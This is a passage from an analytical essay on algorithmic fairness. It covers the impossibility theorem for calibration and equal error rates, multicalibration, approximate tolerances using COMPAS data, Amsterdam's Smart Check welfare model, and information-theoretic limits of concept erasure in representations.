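In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues responded to the conflict by giving up balance and requiring much more calibration. They explain their choice with the example of a weather forecast made a year ahead. For each of ten winter days, the forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecast was as good as possible, yet A's mayor can complain that it gave A's sunny days a higher chance of rain than B's. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't regard the difference as a sign of discrimination.

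They do worry about the redlining problem, in which a score is right on average for a group but wrong for its qualified members. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires scores to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, for every subgroup in a large collection. The subgroups may overlap, and the collection might contain every sufficiently large group defined by a combination of four facts about a person. If the data include income and credit history, and the collection includes a subgroup of creditworthy people in a poor neighbourhood, the bank can no longer give them the neighbourhood's average score.

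The algorithm repeatedly looks for a subgroup whose members with similar scores have outcomes at a rate noticeably different from those scores, and shifts the scores towards that rate, until it finds no such subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the final predictor need be only slightly more complex than the rules that define the subgroups. They also show that applying the procedure to any existing predictor doesn't make it less accurate. But finding a badly scored subgroup in a rich collection can be computationally hard.

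The theorem still applies to multicalibrated scores, which will generally be unbalanced when base rates differ. I think the theorem steered this research well, though, because these researchers accepted the conflict as settled, chose calibration for stated reasons, and repaired its main weakness.

### Did practitioners settle for one metric?

Andrew Bell and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the theorem had led practitioners to enforce one fairness metric at a time. Some research did point that way. Pleiss and colleagues wrote that it "may be advisable to choose only one of these goals", meaning calibration or equal error rates, and Reich and Vijaykumar say that the impossibility results underscored the need to favour some criteria over others. But this is evidence of what researchers advised, and none of these papers counts how many companies or courts enforced a single metric.

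There is another explanation for tools that satisfy only calibration. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error will be close to calibrated without extra effort. A developer who has never heard of the theorem may therefore end up with a calibrated tool. Northpointe was defending COMPAS on grounds similar to calibration before the theorem appeared.

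If practitioners did conclude that they could satisfy only one fairness metric, they were mistaken. Defrance and De Bie (2023) took seven common metrics for yes-or-no predictions, including statistical parity, equal false positive rates and equal PPVs, and worked out which can hold together when base rates differ. Every pair is possible, and so are five sets of three. A combination counts as possible if its equations have a reasonable range of solutions, which does not guarantee that a given dataset supports an accurate classifier among them.

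### Using the theorem against prediction

Rashida Richardson and two co-authors used the theorem in a 2020 brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. They opposed statistical risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system, partly because "different racial fairness metrics are currently irreconcilable". Raghavan cites the brief as an example of impossibility results being used to argue against a whole category of approaches.

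The strength of this argument depends on the alternative. It gives no reason to prefer a judge's own predictions, which face the same conflict. It is a stronger argument against basing detention on predictions at all, a position that the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt defends on the separate ground that punishment should depend on what people have done. Even then, the theorem alone is not enough, because anyone making the argument must also explain why a conflict between metrics is worse than the errors of whatever replaces prediction.

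Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues more broadly that the theorem seems so restrictive because researchers study a single decision in isolation and treat everything around it as fixed. A perfectly accurate tool would meet all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, but on ProPublica's figures it would still flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green argues that if those flags led to detention, the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that discrimination had created.

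Green proposes that governments reduce the social inequalities that make base rates differ, which would bring the groups closer to one of the theorem's exceptions. He also proposes making unfavourable decisions less harmful, for instance by relying less on pretrial detention. This second reform can change what the same error rates mean. If a COMPAS flag brought help instead of jail, the higher false positive rate for Black defendants would mean that more of them got help they didn't need, and their lower false negative rate would mean that fewer of them missed help they did need. Long similarly argues that if people at high risk of rearrest received a cash payment, equalising false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for Black defendants.

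One objection is that someone must still choose a rule. Courts will have to keep deciding bail cases with current base rates, and Raghavan notes that predictions of who needs support will also be either miscalibrated or unequal in their errors. Green accepts the mathematics but disputes its importance. That seems partly right, since the reforms could make the choice of criterion matter much less, but until they happen a judge or legislature has to make it.

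### From risk scores to language models

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, extend the pessimism to large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue that an LLM cannot be fair in general even by a single demanding criterion, for several reasons:

- Developers cannot simply hide sensitive attributes from the model, because these run all through ordinary text. Deleting "Portugal" from a story about Alice, who grew up there and had an easy time on a trip to South America, removes the hint that she visited Brazil.
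- Criteria such as equal error rates need a defined population. A court can check a risk tool on local defendants, but a chatbot has no such population.
- Different uses need different treatment of the same attribute. A lender may want to exclude gender, while a doctor may need to know it.
- Two components that are each fair may be unfair in combination, and many AI products combine several models.

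These difficulties are serious, but they don't amount to an impossibility theorem. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems. Some difficulties, such as secrecy about training data, come from how companies behave. Others depend on current methods, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to apply the standard of fairness that suits each context.

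They advise testing LLMs in particular uses and involving the people affected in designing the tests. An LLM that screens job applicants for one employer has a defined population and makes a yes-or-no decision, so the original theorem applies to it as it does to COMPAS. Anthis and colleagues say the theorem rules out the usual combinations of criteria in real settings "even to an approximation", but whether that is true depends on how close the approximation must be.

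## Does the fairness conflict survive when small differences are allowed?

The exact theorem requires average scores to be identical in both groups, which nobody running a court or a bank needs. An auditor might accept false positive rates that are five percentage points apart. In Broward County, a tolerance of that size leaves nearly all of the conflict in place for risk scores. It removes much of the conflict for yes-or-no labels, though with a tradeoff.

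### What the approximate theorem rules out

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for scores that only nearly meet the conditions. They relax each condition by a proportion ε. With ε = 0.05, people without the outcome could average 0.40 in one group and 0.42 in the other, and calibration could be off by 5% at each score. If a score meets the relaxed conditions, at least one of two things must be true:

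- the groups' base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or
- prediction is nearly perfect, in the sense that people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group.

Here ε is the tolerance, and f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4). As ε shrinks to zero, so does f(ε), and the data must approach one of the exact theorem's two exceptions. Allowing very small differences therefore can't remove the conflict.

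But because of the square root, f shrinks more slowly than the tolerance. At a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, so base rates of 20% and 50% would count as approximately equal. Broward County's base rates, which differ by 12 points, count as approximately equal at any tolerance above about 1.2%, so at 5% the theorem implies nothing about the county. At 1% it does apply, and people with a new arrest would need an average score of about 0.90.

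A direct calculation shows that the bound is loose and that COMPAS still faces the conflict with a five-point tolerance. If rearrested people in a group have an average score of y, calibration requires the rest of the group to average (1 − y) × p/(1 − p), where p is the group's rearrest rate. The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants, whose rearrest rate is 51%, and 0.64 for white defendants, whose rate is 39%. The tolerance helps most if both averages are five points higher for Black defendants. Even then, y has to be at least 0.80 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. COMPAS falls well short of this. If we score each defendant by the rearrest rate of their group's flagged or unflagged members, rearrested people average 0.55 among Black defendants and 0.45 among white defendants.

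### Labels that come within five points

Chouldechova's identity, which ties the error rates and PPV of a label to the base rate, leaves more room. Small differences in three rates can together absorb a 12-point difference in base rates. Suppose the PPV is 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, and the FNR is 55% and 50%. The identity then gives these false positive rates:

- Black defendants: 1.04 × 0.35/0.65 × 0.45 = 0.25
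- white defendants: 0.64 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.50 = 0.21

Every gap is now five points or less. The tradeoff is that the tool flags far fewer Black defendants than COMPAS does and misses more than half of those who are later rearrested.

A real tool can reach such rates. Randomly cancelling 43% of COMPAS's flags on Black defendants and 12% of those on white defendants brings it within the tolerance, though nobody would recommend such a crude method. The table compares the three cases, giving Black defendants first and white defendants second.

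| | COMPAS | Worked example | COMPAS with flags cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63%, 59% | 65%, 60% | 63%, 59% |
| FNR | 28%, 48% | 55%, 50% | 59%, 54% |
| FPR | 45%, 23% | 25%, 21% | 26%, 21% |
| Share of group flagged | 59%, 35% | 35%, 33% | 34%, 31% |
| Unflagged people with a new arrest | 35%, 29% | 43%, 29% | 46%, 31% |

About 1,040 people lose their flag this way, and roughly 650 of them were later arrested again. Cancelling the flags of the lowest scorers first would probably remove fewer correct flags, but the court would still treat defendants differently by race.

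The last row of the table shows that the difference moved to unflagged people, among whom the gap in rearrest rates grows from 6 points to 15. None of the three conditions on labels covers that rate, but the conditions on scores do, because unflagged people have scores too. This is why a five-point tolerance eases the conflict much more for labels than for scores. It also means Anthis and colleagues were too sweeping when they wrote that the theorem rules out the usual combinations of criteria even approximately.

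### How often does a fair selection exist?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked how common such combinations are. Their neatest result replaces PPV with accuracy, the share of all people whom a tool labels correctly. If two groups have identical error rates but base rates that differ by d, their accuracies differ by d × |FPR − FNR|. If each of the three measures may differ by up to γ between the groups, shifting the error rates can offset γ of that difference, and the tolerance on accuracy absorbs another γ. The conditions can therefore hold together whenever the FPR and FNR are within 2γ/d of each other. With a 12-point gap in base rates and a five-point tolerance, the FPR and FNR can be up to 83 points apart, and about 97% of all possible pairs of error rates qualify.

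PPV has no such simple formula, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions by computer. They wrote the identity and the tolerances as a constraint program, rounded every rate to the nearest hundredth, and listed every combination that satisfied the constraints. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points.

The totals mean little by themselves, since a wider tolerance always admits more combinations and many of these may be impossible for any real tool to achieve. The location of the solutions is more useful. With no tolerance, solutions exist only where the base rates are equal. With a tolerance of five points, they are plentiful for base-rate gaps of up to about 20 points, especially when both base rates are near 50%. Solutions are also somewhat more common at higher PPVs, with 7,554 in the lowest quarter of the PPV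 range and 10,007 in the highest.

Bell and colleagues then studied 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, including Ukrainian school-leaving exams, loan defaults in Taiwan and diabetes in Bangladesh. For each task, an optimiser searched for a list of people for whom the FPR, FNR and PPV were similar across groups, with at most 70% of the list having the outcome. "Similar" meant a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, because a tolerance in percentage points is too loose when rates are small. False positive rates of 0.2% and 4% are within five points of each other, although one is 20 times the other.

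Of 32 combinations of task and group, 29 had a solution for at least some lengths of list. The three failures were:

- the German exam, comparing rural and urban students (base rates of 27.0% and 8.6%, a gap of 18.4 points)
- loan defaults, comparing levels of education (a gap of 14.9 points)
- the Ukrainian exam, comparing male and female students (10.7% and 4.3%, a gap of only 6.4 points)

Yet predicting long commutes in New York, compared by race, had solutions despite a gap of 20.6 points. The gap in points is evidently a poor guide when the outcome is rare, since 10.7% is only 6.4 points above 4.3% but two and a half times as large. The accuracy of the list matters too. When Bell and colleagues let 85% of the students on the list have the outcome, the German exam also had a solution, for lists of 5% to 10% of the students.

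The main weakness of this experiment is that the optimiser knows everybody's outcome before it chooses. The experiment shows that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find one from the information available in advance. Bell and colleagues point out that a function could simply memorise the list, and they leave finding a usable model for later work. In the geography exam only 5.3% of students have the outcome, so a list that is 70% correct is 13 times as accurate as one chosen at random, and the experiment doesn't show that a model could achieve this from students' records.

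The ratio test is also lenient for short lists. The diabetes dataset passed it even though 90% of women and 45% of men had the outcome, but only for lists of 5% to 10% of patients. A list that short misses nearly everyone with diabetes in both groups, so the FNRs are bound to be close. If a clinic found 10% of the women with diabetes and 2% of the men with diabetes, the FNRs would be 90% and 98%. These rates would easily pass the test, although women with diabetes would be five times as likely to get help as men with diabetes.

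### What does it cost to close one gap?

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) avoided both problems in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They tested how well their models predicted outcomes in later data, and they compared groups by recall, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool selects (1 − FNR). They studied four programmes that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases.

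| Programme | Selected | Groups compared | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | 500 people | Race | 12% |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | 500 properties | Neighbourhood income | 43% |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | 10,000 students | Age relative to grade | 25% |
| Help for teachers' fundraising appeals, United States | 1,000 appeals | School poverty | 24% |

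Without any adjustment, recall in Kansas was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people in the models that would have been chosen on accuracy alone. Rodolfa and colleagues then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the length of the list fixed, and tested those cut-offs on people from a later period. The gap between white and Black people nearly disappeared. Precision, their name for PPV across the whole list, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

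Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with the Broward County data. They trained their own model to predict arrests for violent crime among 3,377 defendants and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them. With a single cut-off, the court would detain 32% of the Black defendants who had no later violent arrest and 14% of the white ones. Equalising those rates while still detaining 30% of defendants would require a different cut-off for each race. About 14% of the detainees would then be people whom the single cut-off would have released, and released defendants would commit an estimated 7% more violent crime.

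Part of the disagreement is about units. If 15 of every 100 released defendants would later be arrested for a violent crime, a 7% increase means about one more such arrest per 100 released, or per 43 detained. This lowers precision among the detained by roughly 2.5 points, which is more than Rodolfa and colleagues found, but not drastically more. The 7% figure sounds worse because an extra violent crime is worse than a wasted inspection.

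The tasks also differ. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, which suits programmes that offer help, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues equalised false positive rates, which suits detention. Rodolfa and colleagues also used shorter lists. In El Salvador, the list held 10,000 students from cohorts of about 300,000, or roughly 3%. They suspect that short lists allow recall to be equalised with little loss of precision, because near the top of a ranking many people on either side of the cut-off have the outcome, and small changes to the cut-offs are enough. Their evidence for this is thin, since precision held up at every list length they tried in Kansas. They also expect to lose more precision where a model predicts much worse for one group than another, but none of the four programmes was really a test of this.

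Neither study tests the impossibility theorem, because each measures what is lost by equalising one error rate across groups without also requiring equal PPVs. The small losses in San Jose and the large ones in Florida are therefore not evidence for or against the theorem. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that closing a gap in false positive rates usually involves some loss even when base rates are equal.

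Both remedies also require different cut-offs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that when the groups are races, American courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test. The law may therefore be a bigger obstacle than a small loss of accuracy.

### When the records are wrong

All these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are the true ones. Blum and Stangl (2019) showed in *Recovering from Biased Data* that when the records are wrong, a fairness constraint can make a tool more accurate.

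In a small example, two groups of job applicants have 100 people each, and 50 people in each group have strong applications. In both groups, 45 of the strong applicants and 5 of the others would do the job well. But past managers wrongly recorded a random 60% of the good workers in the second group as bad. Only 18 of that group's 50 strong applicants appear to be good, so a learner that minimises errors on the records hires the strong applicants from the first group and nobody from the second. Judged by who would actually do the job well, it makes 60 mistakes.

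If we require equal recall, the rule that makes the fewest recorded errors hires the strong applicants from both groups. Because the managers' errors were random, the recorded good workers in the second group are still a representative sample of the real ones, and 18 of those 20 have strong applications, the same 90% as in the first group. This rule makes 20 actual mistakes instead of 60. On the biased records, though, it looks less accurate than the discriminatory rule, so an analyst who trusted the records would report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy that doesn't exist.

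The result holds only under conditions like those in this example. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends it to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust enough, and the bias in the records stays within certain limits.

The Broward County data measure reoffending by new arrests, so the gap in base rates may partly reflect policing. If police had caught white reoffenders about three-quarters as often as Black reoffenders, and had arrested nobody wrongly, policing would account for the whole gap between 51% and 39%, and the groups would fall under the theorem's second exception. Nobody has shown that this happened. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that uneven policing is less of a concern for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims and offenders report.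 Their figures are therefore more trustworthy on this point than ProPublica's table, which counts new arrests of every kind.

Missed arrests also distort some measures more than others. If police miss offenders at random, recall stays accurate, for the same reason as in the hiring example, but the FPR is distorted because the people with no new arrest include offenders who weren't caught.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

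Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and then tested it on live cases. The system, called Smart Check, scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, none of them nationality or gender. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the project from city documents and from tests the city ran for the reporters.

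The first version was surprisingly similar to COMPAS. It flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who didn't. Among flagged applicants, 67% of the non-Dutch and 60% of the Dutch did need investigating. These figures imply base rates of about 60% and 47%, a slightly wider gap than in Broward County.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. That four-point gap would have fallen within a five-point tolerance, but it meant non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the city did not accept that.

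Smart Check's developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training, and the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished on earlier applications. But when the city piloted the model on all incoming applications in mid-2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations without being much better at finding the right cases. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the assessment from before the pilot, which says that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and chooses cases better.

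In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published in MIT Technology Review, Guo and Geige (2025) treat the experiment's failure as raising the question of whether such programs can ever be fair. The version that the Pulitzer Center republished quotes a critic who saw "unfixable" problems in using the algorithm on real people. Lighthouse Reports invokes the impossibility result directly, comparing the city's efforts to a game of whack-a-mole. It says that narrowing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap in PPV, in the share of people flagged, or in both.

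No one has proved that narrowing one fairness gap must widen another. Cancelling COMPAS flags at random cut the gap in false positive rates from 21 percentage points to 5 and the gap in the share flagged from 24 to 3, without changing the positive predictive values. It did widen the gap in reoffending rates among unflagged people, but a sufficiently accurate model can narrow all of these gaps at once, and the impossibility theorem only prevents them from all reaching zero.

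The theorem also cannot explain what went wrong in the pilot, because it concerns conflicts between criteria and Amsterdam failed on the single criterion it had chosen. Problems with the cut-off and the training labels are more likely causes. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably far too low for live applications. The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias changed direction.

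## How much information is lost when a concept is erased from data?

Amsterdam left nationality and gender out of its welfare model, but it can still be possible to infer them from other facts about an applicant. Concept erasure changes the data so that nobody can infer the attribute from it. Researchers usually apply it to representations (also called embeddings), the lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, an image or a record. A hospital could use it to share representations of its X-rays without revealing the erased attribute.

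Several theorems limit how much other information can remain after a concept is erased. The limit is mild when measured in bits, but can be much more serious when the erased concept is related to the task.

### Counting the bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). For eight equally likely job applicants, the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of them. Suppose four are women and four are men, and let A stand for gender. Knowing A leaves four possible applicants, so the remaining uncertainty, H(X|A), is 2 bits. The mutual information I(Z;X) = H(X) − H(X|Z) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X.

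Suppose we now pair each woman with a man and publish only the pair's number, Z. Each number leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so Z keeps 2 of the 3 bits. Z reveals nothing about gender because every pair contains one woman and one man.

No method can keep more than 2 bits here and still hide gender completely. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, show that if Z reveals nothing about A, then I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A). The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three random quantities:

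I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

The first term on the right is zero because Z contains no information about A. The last is zero because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. That leaves I(Z;X|A), which cannot exceed the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

The necessary loss is therefore H(X) − H(X|A), the information that X held about A. If A has two values, this is at most 1 bit, however rich the data.

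Partial erasure allows more to survive. For each amount of information u that an eraser keeps, the "erasure funnel" gives the smallest possible leakage about A, written ε(u). Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues take its bounds from earlier research on privacy:

max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u × I(A;X)/H(X).

An eraser that keeps 2.5 bits about the applicants must leak at least 0.5 bits about gender, and at least one such eraser leaks no more than 0.83. In this example, an eraser can reach the lower figure by tossing a coin for each applicant and publishing the applicant's identity on heads and the pair number on tails. This keeps 2.5 bits on average and leaks 0.5.

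### Does the bound apply to real representations?

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that:

- the eraser sees X but not A
- X, Z and A each have finitely many possible values
- no value of X occurs in more than one group
- X has more possible values than A.

The method also requires the probability of each value within each group. It matches values across groups, as in the pairing of applicants, and reaches the bound if the groups have the same probabilities, possibly in a different order.

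They write that the bound cannot be reached when the lists differ, but this is true only of erasers that always give the same input the same code. Suppose there are four women and two men, and a random applicant is equally likely to be a woman or a man. The eraser gives each woman a different one of four codes. It assigns each man a different pair of those codes and picks one of the two by coin toss. All four codes are then equally likely for either gender, and code and gender together identify the person. The code therefore keeps 1.5 bits of information about the applicant, which is exactly the bound, H(X|A).

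A randomised eraser can always reach the bound when the groups don't overlap. To hide gender, for example, it can publish each real record next to a random one from the other group, always putting the woman's record first. Nobody can tell which record is real, so nobody can infer the applicant's gender, and no more information is lost than the bound requires. But an employer who wants to know whether the real applicant is qualified now has two records to choose from, so keeping as much information as possible doesn't guarantee keeping what the employer needs.

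The theorem also assumes that the data take finitely many values, but representations are effectively continuous. Specifying a continuous vector exactly takes unlimited bits, so the ceiling H(X|A) becomes infinite and rules nothing out. The ceiling is finite if the sample is treated as the full set of possible vectors. With 10,000 distinct vectors in each of two groups, H(X|A) is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, and any one-to-one pairing between the groups counts as perfect erasure. But the pairing doesn't specify how to encode a new vector, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

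The experiments were consistent with this. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues first drew 10,000 three-dimensional points for each of two groups from finite sets with known probabilities. Their method hid the group whether or not the two lists of probabilities matched, but it kept as much information as the bound allows only when they did. Two linear methods leaked a lot about the group, while two earlier nonlinear methods hid it but destroyed much of the other information.

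The researchers then erased gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from embeddings of online comments, which were sorted into six religious categories. The paper calls the comment embeddings "GPT-4 representations", but they come from text-embedding-3-large, a separate OpenAI model that turns each comment into 3,072 numbers. The probabilities were unknown here, so the researchers estimated them from samples. In their plots, the method leaked less about the erased concept than its rivals did and kept about as much information as the nonlinear rivals. It also made predictions of a comment's toxicity less dependent on religion, with little extra error.

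These are good results, but they don't show perfect erasure on real data. The leakage measurements come from a small neural network trained with default settings to recover the attribute. A better network may still recover it when this one can't.

### Linear erasure and what it leaves behind

A more modest goal is to hide the attribute from linear models, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that this succeeds exactly when every group has the same average representation. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average representation, so groups with the same average representation also have the same average score. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, no linear predictor of the group can then do better than giving everyone the same score. If the averages differ,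 a linear predictor can exploit the difference. The LEACE method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data.

Linear erasure can leave a concept fully recoverable, as the XOR problem shows. One group contains the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so linear erasure leaves the data unchanged, and a small nonlinear network can still identify every point's group.

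A single linear unit can do better than chance here, since it can get three of the four points right. The guarantee covers average scores and methods such as logistic regression, but not every yes-or-no rule that applies a cut-off to a linear score. The claim in the abstract of *LEACE* that the method prevents "all linear classifiers from detecting a concept" is therefore too broad.

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using representations from the language model BERT. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, which they call "perfect erasure". Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased representations,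 it rose to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement.

Specialists have mostly been careful not to claim more about erasure than they proved. Belrose and colleagues say that they studied only linear erasure, and they conjecture that stopping every nonlinear method without damaging the data is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. But some people take "erased" to mean more than this when they check their work. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a common audit in which the owner of the data trains a linear model on the erased representations and looks for chance-level performance. A fully trained logistic regression must perform at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so passing the audit on that data is no evidence about new data or nonlinear models.

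### When the attribute is related to the task

Suppose that three of the four men and one of the four women among the eight applicants are qualified. The least harmful pairing has one pair in which both people are qualified, one in which neither is, and two in which only the man is. An employer who sees only pair numbers must treat both people in a pair alike. Selecting only the fully qualified pair wrongly rejects two of the four men. Also selecting the two pairs in which only the man is qualified wrongly accepts two of the four women. Either way, the two groups' error rates add up to 50%.

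Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that no rule that selects the same share of both groups can do better. The groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, here 75% minus 25%. Since 75% of the men are qualified, a rule that selects a share s of them must be wrong about at least |0.75 − s| of them. For the women the minimum is |s − 0.25|, and the two can't add up to less than 0.5. Any decision that uses only a perfectly erased representation selects both groups at the same rate, so the theorem applies. If selection rates may differ, the minimum total of the two error rates falls by the size of the difference.

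Zhao and Gordon tested this on American census data from 1994, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a network to predict who earned that much, and penalised it when a second network could infer gender from its internal representation. The last column of the table shows the theorem's minimum, calculated from the measured gap in selection rates.

| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Men's plus women's error | Gap in selection rates | Least possible summed error |
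|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

The theorem explains little of what happened. Equal selection rates require the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 19.7%, and the original network's already added up to 27.5%, so the theorem doesn't rule out closing the gap with no extra errors. Most of the gap closed with less than one extra percentage point of overall error. The steep rise in the last row came from the training method. The bound is even further below the actual errors in Broward County, where it requires a sum of at least 12% and COMPAS's error rates for Black and white defendants already add up to 69%.

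Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, consider a much stronger requirement than equal selection on one dataset. A curator fixes a representation once and wants to guarantee that any classifier built on it will be fair, whatever the task. They call this "basically a futile effort". The proof for equal selection rates is short. Any classifier that doesn't treat everyone alike accepts some people and rejects others, so there is always a possible population in which it accepts everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other.

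Equal selection rates are possible if the population is fixed in advance, but another theorem by Lechner and colleagues rules out equal error rates across different tasks. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions of both who will repay a loan and who will finish a degree. Someone could use the loan rule to pick students, or the degree rule to pick borrowers, and a guarantee for every classifier has to cover these misuses too. It can do so only if the groups have equal base rates in both tasks.

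"Futile" is reasonable for a guarantee covering every user and every population, but too strong for a curator who knows roughly who will apply and what for. One of the paper's examples also fails. In it, a bank branch has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data had 10,000 and 20,000. Equal selection compares rates within each group, so the sizes of the groups don't matter. Only a change in the kind of people within a group can break the guarantee. *Fair Representation*, a 2021 paper on the same problem, acknowledges that exact guarantees conflict with the fairness theorem and offers approximate ones for tasks not yet specified.

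### Did the bounds push research towards particular tasks?

The influence is explicit in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), which restates Zhao and Gordon's bound and, "in light of such inherent trade-off", aims for equal error rates instead of equal selection rates. Error rates depend on the true outcome, so equalizing them requires labels for a particular task.

He and colleagues took a similar step after proving a conflict of their own. They studied 19,237 chest X-rays that a hospital might share to help others detect a collapsed lung, while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A score that averages 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the others, regardless of the tube, would average 0.88 across images with a tube and 0.11 across the rest. LEACE has to make those two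 averages equal, so it must either remove the score's signal or make scores depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

This also suggests why the gap in the BERT experiment could return. Erasure had equalised the averages for men and women overall, but not within each profession. Fully hiding an attribute doesn't solve the problem either. In the applicant example, a mixed pair's number doesn't reveal gender on its own, but anyone who also learns that the person is qualified knows that he is a man.

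The remedy of He and colleagues equalises averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. It is meant to remove only the information about the tube that the diagnosis doesn't already reveal. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost under LEACE, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

The wider shift is harder to attribute to these theorems. Lechner and colleagues note that earlier methods for equalising error rates already used task labels, because the definition requires them. Research on general-purpose erasure has also continued. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses no task labels and reports better results than competing methods that do.

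### Nonlinear erasure and language models

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that earlier nonlinear methods still let a suitable classifier recover part of the attribute they were meant to erase. Their method repeatedly reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. With suitable settings, this measure is zero only when the two are independent. They also found that erasure did less damage to representations from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information better.

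Simai and colleagues train one network to compress each representation and another to rebuild the representation from the compressed version and the attribute. In the eight-applicant example, the first network would produce the pair number, and the second would use that number and the gender to recover the person. If the representation can be rebuilt perfectly and the compressed version is independent of the attribute, the compressed version keeps exactly H(X|A) bits. Their proof assumes discrete data in which the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. They also say training isn't guaranteed to reach this ideal.

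Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' bound applies to both methods because each computes its output from X alone. It limits how much information the methods can keep if they erase the concept, but it can't be used to check whether they have erased it.

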